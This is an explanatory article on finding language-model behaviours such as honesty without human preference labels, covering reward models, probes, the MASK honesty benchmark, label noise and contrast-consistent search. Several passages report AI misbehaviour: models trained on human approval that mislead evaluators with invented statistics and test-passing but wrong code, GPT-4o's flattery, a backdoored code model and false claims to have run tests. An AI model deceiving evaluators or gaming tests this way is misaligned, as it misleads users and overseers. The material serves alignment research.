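# Discovering good and bad behaviours in language models without human preference labels

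## What counts as a behaviour, a label and unsupervised discovery

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. It writes by picking one token after another. Developers train the model on a very large collection of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. This further training usually relies on people who compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Research on unsupervised behaviour discovery tries to find regular patterns in what a model does, including honesty and dishonesty, automatically and without those marks, so that the findings do not depend on uncertain human judgements about individual answers.

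Methods vary widely in how much they still rely on human judgement. Some need ten written rules, while others need only a set of prompts. A reader who doesn't know how ordinary training works could easily miss these differences.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model that has been through only the first round of training, and it only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Base models also reproduce whatever patterns their training text contains, including misinformation and toxic language (*From Tokens To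 Agents*, 2026).

The standard recipe for turning a pretrained language model into one that follows instructions comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A preference label is a person's judgement that one output is better than another. The team used these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. The last stage used 31,000 further prompts and no new human labels. The first model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model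 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

An example makes the reward model more concrete. A user asks an assistant that has no means of running code, "Did you run the tests on this script?" Answer A is "Yes, and they all passed." Answer B is "No, I can't run code here, so please run them yourself." A labeller marks B as better. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference into a probability:

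P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives B a score of 1.5 and A a score of 0.5, it predicts a 73% chance that a labeller prefers B. Training raises this probability for every pair where the labeller chose B, and after thousands of pairs the reward model can score answers that nobody has read.

Labellers preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should draw only on supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. But Ouyang and colleagues say explicitly that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general. Later variants change the training method more than the source of the judgement. Direct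 preference optimization drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop but still needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, according to the overview in *Large Language Models* (2026).

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced part of the human labelling with a list of written principles. They gave an instruction-following model prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, then told it to criticise each answer against a principle and rewrite it. They trained a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produced two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picked the one that better fitted a principle from the list. Reinforcement learning followed as before, with these choices replacing human labels for harmlessness. A language model that scores or compares outputs against written criteria is called a judge model.

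The list held about ten principles, whereas preference training typically uses tens of thousands of labels. People were still heavily involved. Training used human labels for helpfulness, crowdworkers had written prompts to bait the model, and the team admits it picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Bai and colleagues also argue that anyone who builds a general AI system chooses some set of principles for it, even if those principles stay hidden or implicit.

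Judge models are now routine, mainly because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more as of 2026, and a machine label less than a cent. He describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and machine labels as low in noise but high in bias, so a judge model tends to repeat the same mistakes. He says machine feedback has not fully replaced human data.

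### Activations, directions and probes

Preference labels and written principles both concern the text that a model produces. Other methods use the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. For each token, the model passes a long list of these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer alters the list. A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space along which some property of the text varies.

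We measure how far a text lies along a direction by multiplying its activation by the direction entry by entry and adding the results. In a toy three-dimensional space with the direction (1, 0, −1), the activation (2, 1, −1) scores 3 and (−1, 4, 1) scores −2. If the direction tracked sentiment, the first text might be a warm review and the second a hostile one.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with introducing linear probes in 2016, and gives the simplest version, which averages the score over the n tokens of a text:

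f = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations and w is the direction. Researchers normally use labelled examples to find w. They collect activations from texts that contain a concept and texts that lack it, then fit w to separate the two groups. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) applies this procedure to corporate sustainability language. An ordinary probe therefore still depends on people's labels, even though it ignores the model's answers. It also depends on the concept lying along a line. *Activations as Features* (2025) describes this as something researchers hope for, and cites evidence that it holds for sentiment and for real-world places and times.

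Researchers can also get a direction from little more than a trait's name. In the persona-vector method that Lambert describes, a language model is given a trait and a short description, such as sycophancy, meaning excessive agreeableness and flattery. It writes some instructions that bring the trait out and others that suppress it. The target model answers questions under both, and the direction v is the average activation under the first kind of instruction minus the average under the second. Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. Steering is a useful check on a probe, because a direction can correlate with a property without affecting what the model does.

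### Behaviours, capabilities and single outputs

A behaviour is a pattern in what a model does across many inputs. For example, a model has a behaviour if it falsely claims to have run tests in a third of the cases where it cannot run code. A single false claim is only an output, because models pick tokens partly at random and the same prompt might produce a truthful answer next time.

A capability is what a model can do when it is set to do it. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models use dangerous tools under pressure, separates what models can do from what they would do. It finds the two largely unrelated, and more capable models were not inherently safer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" to mean a systematic tendency to produce a particular behaviour, and gives it a different mathematical form from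 a capability. More capability is never worse, so the chance of success on a task rises steadily with the model's level θ. This chance has the form σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply the curve rises. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only while θ lies within a band.

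They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the third option and a timid one takes the first, and both do worse on average than if they had taken the second. One of the four tendencies they measure, making claims about things one does not know, bears directly on honesty. A model with too much of this tendency invents facts, and one with too little declines to answer questions it could have answered. So even after a method has found a behaviour and can turn it up or down, researchers still have to determine how much of it is good.

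### Honesty and accuracy

Tests of language models often conflate honesty, which means saying what one believes, with accuracy, which means being right. To separate the two, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that it gives the same answer when asked again. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. The test does not need to settle whether a model believes anything in the human sense.

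The team then puts the model under pressure, for example by asking for a press statement that would read better with a false figure. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy. One of the facts in the benchmark is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. When a model has to state whether the rate was above 5%, its belief can be accurate or inaccurate and its statement can be honest or a lie, so there are four possible outcomes.

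| Belief, from neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

The statement in the last row is true but still counts as a lie under the definition, because it contradicts the answer the model gives when left alone.

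Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Those models are now old, so the figures can't be used to judge current ones. They do show that accuracy and honesty differ in practice as well as by definition, so a method that finds "truth" in a model has not necessarily found honesty. The measurement also has weaknesses. It relies on a judge model to extract the belief and the statement from the text, and the full automated verdict matched the researchers' manual labels in 86.4% of 150 checked cases. It also relies on people to write the pressure prompts, because machine-written ones were poor and repetitive.

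Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) define honesty differently in *BEHONEST*, where it includes admitting what one does not know, not deceiving, and staying consistent. A model loses marks for honesty on their test if it changes its answer when the spacing of the prompt changes. Ren and colleagues would say that a model with inconsistent answers has no belief on the matter, and so cannot lie about it. Chern and colleagues also count how often a model misleads a burglar about which object is worth stealing, which they call deception with a positive purpose. Many people would approve of that lie, so deciding whether a behaviour is dishonest is separate from deciding whether it is bad, and people make both decisions.

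### Specifying, eliciting and discovering

The tests above start from a definition that somebody wrote. Writing this definition is called specification, and it can go wrong if the definition doesn't match what people meant, even when no model is involved.

Elicitation is getting a model to show a concept or skill that people have already named. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool released by Anthropic, automatically generates scenarios for a behaviour that a researcher has specified and measures how often and how severely it appears. The persona-vector method is also a form of elicitation, applied to activations.

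Discovery, in the strict sense, means finding a behaviour that nobody had named beforehand. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated techniques to elicit more than 1,300 behavioural patterns, many of a kind that would otherwise appear only after widespread use. Researchers could not have listed these patterns in advance and written a test for each.

The literature does not always follow this usage. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) look for a direction in a model's activations that separates true answers from false ones, without using labels. They chose truth as their target in advance, so in the terms used here their method is unsupervised elicitation. Whether a method needs labels is a separate question from whether its target must be named in advance.

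### A scale of human input

What people contribute can be set out on a scale. It runs from verdicts on individual outputs to almost nothing before the method starts.

| Human input | What people supply | What the method has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on outputs | A verdict on each of many answers or pairs of answers | Extend the verdicts to new answers |
| Written principles applied by a judge model | A few sentences of criteria | Apply the criteria to every answer |
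| A named concept or a pair of contrasting words | A word such as "honest", often with its opposite | Find the pattern that matches the word |
| A logical constraint only | A rule that the target must obey | Find a pattern that obeys the rule |
| Unlabelled prompts only | A set of prompts, and a reading of the results afterwards | Find patterns worth reading |

The question about the test run and its two answers can illustrate all of these. With labels on outputs, a person reads "Yes, and they all passed" beside "No, I can't run code here" and marks the second as better. The accuracy of that label depends on what the person knows. Someone who does not know that the assistant cannot run code may well prefer the first, reassuring answer.

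With written principles, a judge model, rather than a person, compares this pair. It receives the question, both answers and a principle such as "Prefer the answer that does not claim actions the assistant did not take", and it picks the second answer. The same judge could pick the first under a principle that favours the answer that would leave the user more confident.

With a named concept, a researcher supplies only a word or two, such as "honest" and "dishonest". The researcher has the model answer unrelated questions under each instruction, and takes the difference between the average activations as a direction. The two answers about the test run are then scored along this direction. If the direction represents honesty, the admission scores higher. But it may instead represent something that tends to accompany the instruction, such as a formal tone. The words still determine the direction's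 sign, meaning which end of the contrast is the honest one.

A logical constraint does not by itself identify which answers are true. "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to whether the tests ran, so their probabilities of being true should add up to one. Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, looks for a direction in the activations that satisfies this constraint across many questions. Internal coherence maximization, in which a model labels a set of examples so that the labels fit together, also relies on consistency instead of human judgments. Probabilities of 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" satisfy the constraint, but so do 0.9 and 0.1, so something else has to determine the sign of the direction. Even then, the result only indicates which answer the model represents as true. Assessing whether the model is honest still requires comparing that answer with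 the one it gives.

With unlabelled prompts only, nobody sets out to look for honesty. The question about the tests is one prompt among thousands, and the model writes its own replies, some like the first answer and some like the second. A program sorts the replies, or the activations behind them, into groups. "Yes, and they all passed" might be grouped with "I have checked that link" and "I measured it twice", and a person reading the group could recognise claims about actions that never took place. It might equally be grouped with other replies that open with "Yes", which is a real pattern but of no interest. A person still has to name the pattern and judge whether it is bad, but only after the program has formed the groups.

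The scale ranks methods by how directly people judge outputs, not by effort, since writing ten principles can take less work than preparing a good set of prompts. Methods can also mix inputs, as when Bai and colleagues' constitutional training used written principles for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

"Unsupervised" at any point on the scale means without human judgement of individual outputs, but people still influence the results. They wrote most of the text on which base models train. If a model has a direction that separates honest passages from dishonest ones, that is because people wrote both kinds and wrote about the difference. Imitating human text can also teach a model common misconceptions, as Burns and colleagues note, so a method that uses no labels may still recover what people widely believe rather than what is true. Assistant models have also been shaped by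 the preferences of particular labellers before any discovery method is applied. Researchers then choose the prompts, the wording of the contrasts and the layer to read. Most of them score the method against golden labels, a benchmark's reference answers, so the evaluation depends on human input even when the method uses no labels.

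## Why researchers want to do without human preference labels

The case for doing without preference labels has four premises: human judgements of model outputs are uncertain; training on them passes their faults on to the model; people can only ask for, or test for, behaviours they foresee; and a trained model already represents behaviours such as honesty, so researchers need only find them, not teach them. Faulty labels are a reason to want an alternative, but whether one exists depends mostly on the fourth premise, which has the weakest evidence.

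### How uncertain human judgements are

A preference label can be unreliable for several reasons. An undecided or inattentive labeller might choose differently on another day, which is random error. Two attentive labellers may want different things from an answer, which is disagreement over values. A labeller may also lack the knowledge or time to check which answer is better.

Researchers can measure random error by asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them, ten participants compared pairs of answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it only slightly better. Suppose that each judgement matches the person's settled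 preference with probability p, and that the two sessions are independent. Both judgements then point the same way with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so about one judgement in five goes against the labeller's settled preference. The estimate is rough because there were only ten participants.

Averaging over many judges removes this kind of error. Suppose that 25 people judge a pair independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right when at least 13 of them are, which happens with probability

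Σ (k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(25−k) ≈ 0.85

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 25. With 101 people the probability rises to about 98%. But the calculation only works if the errors are independent. If all 25 people share a misconception, the majority is as wrong as any one of them. And if an answer is so misleading that each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 25 is right just 15% of the time, so averaging makes things worse.

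How often people agree depends heavily on the task. *TaP* (2025), which presents a way to generate preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs when they could choose either response or a tie. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of models' social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of samples and all three differed on 8%, so on average two annotators agreed about 57% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. For conversations in dementia care, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 among three raters, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

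These figures do not show why the annotators differed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded people discussing their disagreements. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals for safety research, with four scoring each proposal. Working alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They then talked in pairs, and a language model sorted the transcripts by the cause of each disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which is random error. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is largely a matter of values. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in another 9%, one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. So in roughly a third of the disagreements, at least one researcher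 lacked the knowledge to judge which proposal was better.

Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had discussed the questions and Baig and colleagues counted only judgements made with strong confidence. Collecting human labels carefully can therefore fix part of the problem, but it helps much less with questions about future AI systems, because nobody yet has the facts.

### Disagreement as evidence about values

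Treating all disagreement between annotators as labelling error would throw away information. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two large sets of preference labels in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements that the team read by hand, the length of the answers played a part in 38% of cases from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%.

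One prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One response described such a server, and the other displayed a command prompt ready for input. Both are sensible readings of the request, so there is no correct label that averaging people's labels could recover.

Ordinary preference training already hides disagreement between annotators. Developers usually take the majority label for each pair, and Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting reward models favour one answer about as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree. Even on MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, one such model gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.66. Zhang and colleagues instead kept every annotator's label and trained the reward model to predict a distribution of scores, which made it better at identifying contested pairs.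 This approach needs more human judgement. An unsupervised method that returned only a single judgement of which answer is better would also hide disagreement, and there would be no individual labels from which to recover it.

The objection is weaker for honesty than for style. People can reasonably disagree about how long an answer should be, but whether an assistant ran the tests on a script is a matter of fact. Deciding whether a particular falsehood is acceptable still requires a value judgement.

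Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions at different times gave nearly unrelated answers. They argue that some labellers likewise answer because the task requires it, while others make up a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Labellers can also understand the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking each labeller twice does not reveal this difference, since each may apply their own meaning consistently.

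Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two existing datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistent annotators added only random noise, removing them should hardly change a large panel's averages, so the team concludes that their errors lean in particular directions. Some reversals probably happened by chance, because a smaller panel will tip a few close votes. The team does not want to abandon human feedback. They think averaging works where labellers understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and are asked neutrally, and that many plain comparisons of quality meet these conditions.

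### What training does with faulty labels

Training on feedback pushes a model towards whatever raises its score. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, a reward model that imitates them will score those answers highly. Training can then raise the score by making wrong answers more persuasive instead of less frequent. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens under a standard training procedure that isn't intended to produce a misleading model.

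The team used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The team trained it in two separate runs, one with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and the other with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of different models. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs. The team had too few human verdicts on these programs to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly write a few simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

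People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, written by the model before or after training, without knowing which version had written them. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Training set-up | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
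|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from task verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. In the first, people judging the trained model did worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, because readers used their full three minutes with both models and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, whereas the earlier model had often contradicted itself. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set.

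Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. But the reference answers for the reading task came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. The experiment is therefore evidence that hurried human judgement is unreliable when measured against slower human judgement. People could not provide such reference answers for tasks they cannot check even with unlimited time.

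The models in this experiment are small and old, but a related fault later appeared in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI partly attributed the problem to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This diagnosis does not come from a controlled experiment, and it concerns flattery more than factual error, but it fits the same pattern, in which training on approval produces more of what people approve of.

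### Behaviours that nobody foresaw

Preference labels are better than written rules for catching behaviour that nobody anticipated. Someone who writes a principle or a test has to imagine the behaviour first, while a person comparing two answers can mark down a strange reply without having thought of it before.

Human labels lose their advantage if the behaviour never comes up in the labelled data. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million replies. A set of 100,000 labelled replies has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case, while a service that sends ten million replies a day will produce about ten.

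Labellers can also miss a common behaviour. The students in the programming experiment tended to look first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. After training, the model made fewer of those mistakes. Its incorrect programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs passed. A labeller saw one program at a time, and the change only became clear when researchers compared many programs from before and after training.

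This is the motive for automated searches for unforeseen behaviours, such as the one behind *WeirdChat*. It is a reason to use a program to find behaviours, but not to exclude people from judging them, since a pattern is much easier to judge once somebody has described it and given examples.

### Whether the model already represents the behaviour

Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search, argues that unsupervised methods should hold up better than supervised ones as models surpass human knowledge. If developers train a very capable model to make statements that human evaluators believe, the evaluators cannot assess its most difficult claims. The developers can either restrict the model to claims that people can check, which leaves much of its knowledge unused, or reward difficult claims as well, including some false ones.

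A method that uses no human verdicts avoids this dilemma. It also treats a question the same way whether or not people know the answer. Burns concludes that if such a method works on questions with known answers, that is meaningful evidence that it will work on harder ones. A method that learns from labels gives weaker evidence, because the labels become unreliable when questions are too hard for people.

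This works only if the model internally represents whether text is true. Burns expects that it will, because accurate text usually continues accurately, so tracking accuracy helps a model predict what comes next. Neural networks also often represent useful features along simple directions. Contrast-consistent search relies on the fact that truth follows logical rules that few other features follow. Burns predicts that future models will represent truths unknown to people, but does not claim that experiments on existing models have shown this.

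Some evidence supports this. A model that labelled its own examples beat human raters on one task, guessing an author's gender from a text. But Wen and colleagues' experiment on misleading answers gives reason for caution. They tested a probe built from a model's activations when it answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is a helpful AI. Earlier researchers had built a probe this way for a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger was present, and it identified the flawed code almost perfectly. An improved version of the probe did little better than chance on the programs that had misled the students.

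The probe may have failed because the model did not represent its programs as wrong, or because it represented this along a direction that the probe missed. The probe used labels, so its failure is not direct evidence against unsupervised methods. But it shows that a method can succeed on a behaviour that researchers planted in a model and fail on one that arose in ordinary training.

### Whether models are better judges than people

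The simplest replacement for human labels would be to ask models which outputs are better, if their answers were accurate. On everyday comparisons, their labels come close to people's. In the dementia-care study, a model's label matched the human majority on 81.3% of 400 pairs. *TaP* reports that models agreed with one another on more than 90% of pairs, well above the rate among people. But models that learned from much the same text may share misconceptions and agree on wrong answers, so high agreement does not establish accuracy.

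*TASTE* is a harder test. It uses 92 pairs of research proposals. For each pair, a researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident after discussion. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

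The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. A commenter on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong pointed out that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models wrote little and could not search the web, so neither side may have shown its best judgement.

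These scores do not refute Burns. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with human experts because they had no other standard, so a model with better judgement than the experts would score lower wherever it disagreed with them. The test also records a model's stated verdict, while Burns's argument concerns what a model represents internally. For now, though, the results do rule out the assumption that a developer can replace expert labels on difficult questions with a model's stated opinion and lose nothing.

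### What a model inherits from human text

A model trained on human text inherits human uncertainty even if nobody labels its outputs. Writers' random mistakes may largely cancel out over billions of passages, but shared misconceptions do not. The text also contains every side of most moral disputes, so the model learns many views of what is good, with no indication of which is correct. A method without labels may therefore replace the uncertainty of about 40 contractors with that of everyone whose writing is in the training data.

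Burns accepts part of this. Representing what a person would say is true helps a model predict human text, and Burns suspects that current models may represent little beyond that. A more capable model might also represent what is actually true, and a search for truth could then find what a person would say instead. Burns expects a model to have only a few such features, because keeping track of what one particular person, such as Bill Gates, would think of every claim rarely helps with prediction. Researchers could therefore list the candidates and use a small amount of extra information to choose between them.

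One source of that information is a set of questions on which common belief is wrong but somebody knows the right answer. Using them would take far fewer human judgements than ordinary preference training, but those judgements would have to be correct. On questions that nobody can answer, researchers would have to assume that the feature they chose still corresponds to the truth.

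## Finding truth by logical consistency: contrast-consistent search

If a model represents whether text is true, contrast-consistent search (CCS) is meant to find the direction in its activations that does so, without using labelled answers. Burns and colleagues rely on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Features such as length or tone need not follow this rule.

### How the method works

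Researchers start with a set of yes-or-no questions and write out each one with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two versions form a contrast pair, and nobody needs to know which is true. The researchers run the model on each version and record its activations at the last token.

The "Yes" and "No" versions of a question differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and the last word tends to affect the activations more. To remove its effect, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Suppose that along some direction "Are cats mammals?" scores 6 with "Yes" and −6 with "No", while "Are cats reptiles?" scores 4 and −4. The averages are 5 and −5. Subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 for the mammal question and −1 and 1 for the reptile question, so the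 direction now separates true versions from false ones.

A probe then turns each adjusted activation x into a probability that the text is true:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is the direction, b is a constant and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

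L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The squared minimum is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one probability is close to zero. A useless probe could satisfy the consistency loss alone by giving 0.5 to everything, or the confidence loss alone by giving 0 to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
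|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting values and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and read anything above 0.5 as "yes". The pair in the top row gives 0.85, so its answer is "yes".

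The pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) give opposite answers but have the same loss. Swapping the two probabilities in any pair changes neither the consistency loss, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², nor the minimum of the two. Swapping them in every pair therefore leaves the total loss unchanged, so the method cannot determine the sign of the direction.

Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each probe both ways on the test questions and reporting the higher accuracy. This uses the reference answers and means no probe can score below 50%. They also described a way to find the sign without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that contains this joint statement is the false one. They did not use this method in their experiments, and it requires the model to handle "and" correctly.

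### The original results

The experiments tested six models, all small and old by current standards, on ten datasets. The tasks included classifying reviews as positive or negative, identifying the topic of an article, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and choosing the more sensible ending to a story. The team used 1,000 examples from most datasets and phrased each task in about nine ways. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

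The table compares CCS with the models' own answers, adjusted so that each model chose the two answers equally often. It also includes a simpler unsupervised method, the top principal component, which is the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. The supervised probe was trained on labels and serves as a ceiling.

| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
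|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

CCS closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between the models' own answers and the supervised probe. It was also less sensitive to the wording of the task. The standard deviation of its accuracy across phrasings was 3.2 points, against 6.1 for the models' own answers. A direction found on one dataset often worked on others. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. This transfer is the paper's best evidence that the method finds something that isn't specific to one dataset.

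The team also tried to make the models answer wrongly by beginning each prompt with absurd answers to other questions, for example that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, but other results weaken the evidence. The false answers barely affected most of the other models. Putting correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the odd format may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy more than the falsehoods did. CCS also kept its accuracy only on activations from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the prompt. On activations from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

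Burns acknowledged that the experiments did not show that existing models have beliefs in any strong sense, or that researchers could separate what a model believes from what a person would say. They also did not show that CCS recovers knowledge that people lack, or that it detects when a model is actively deceiving someone, because good tests for these did not yet exist. Burns regarded the method as a prototype, and its accuracy still occasionally dropped to chance.

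### Other features with the same loss

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, whether it is done in every pair or only in some. Swapping in only some pairs is a much more serious problem than the unknown sign. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions.

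To prove this, let h be any rule that assigns each question either 0 or 1, and define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is then (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's answer to the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h.

For example, let h be 1 if a question mentions a banana and 0 if it does not.

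| Question | Right answer | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Banana probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Loss for each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are bananas a fruit? | Yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Do bananas grow underground? | No | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 equal to 5? | No | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

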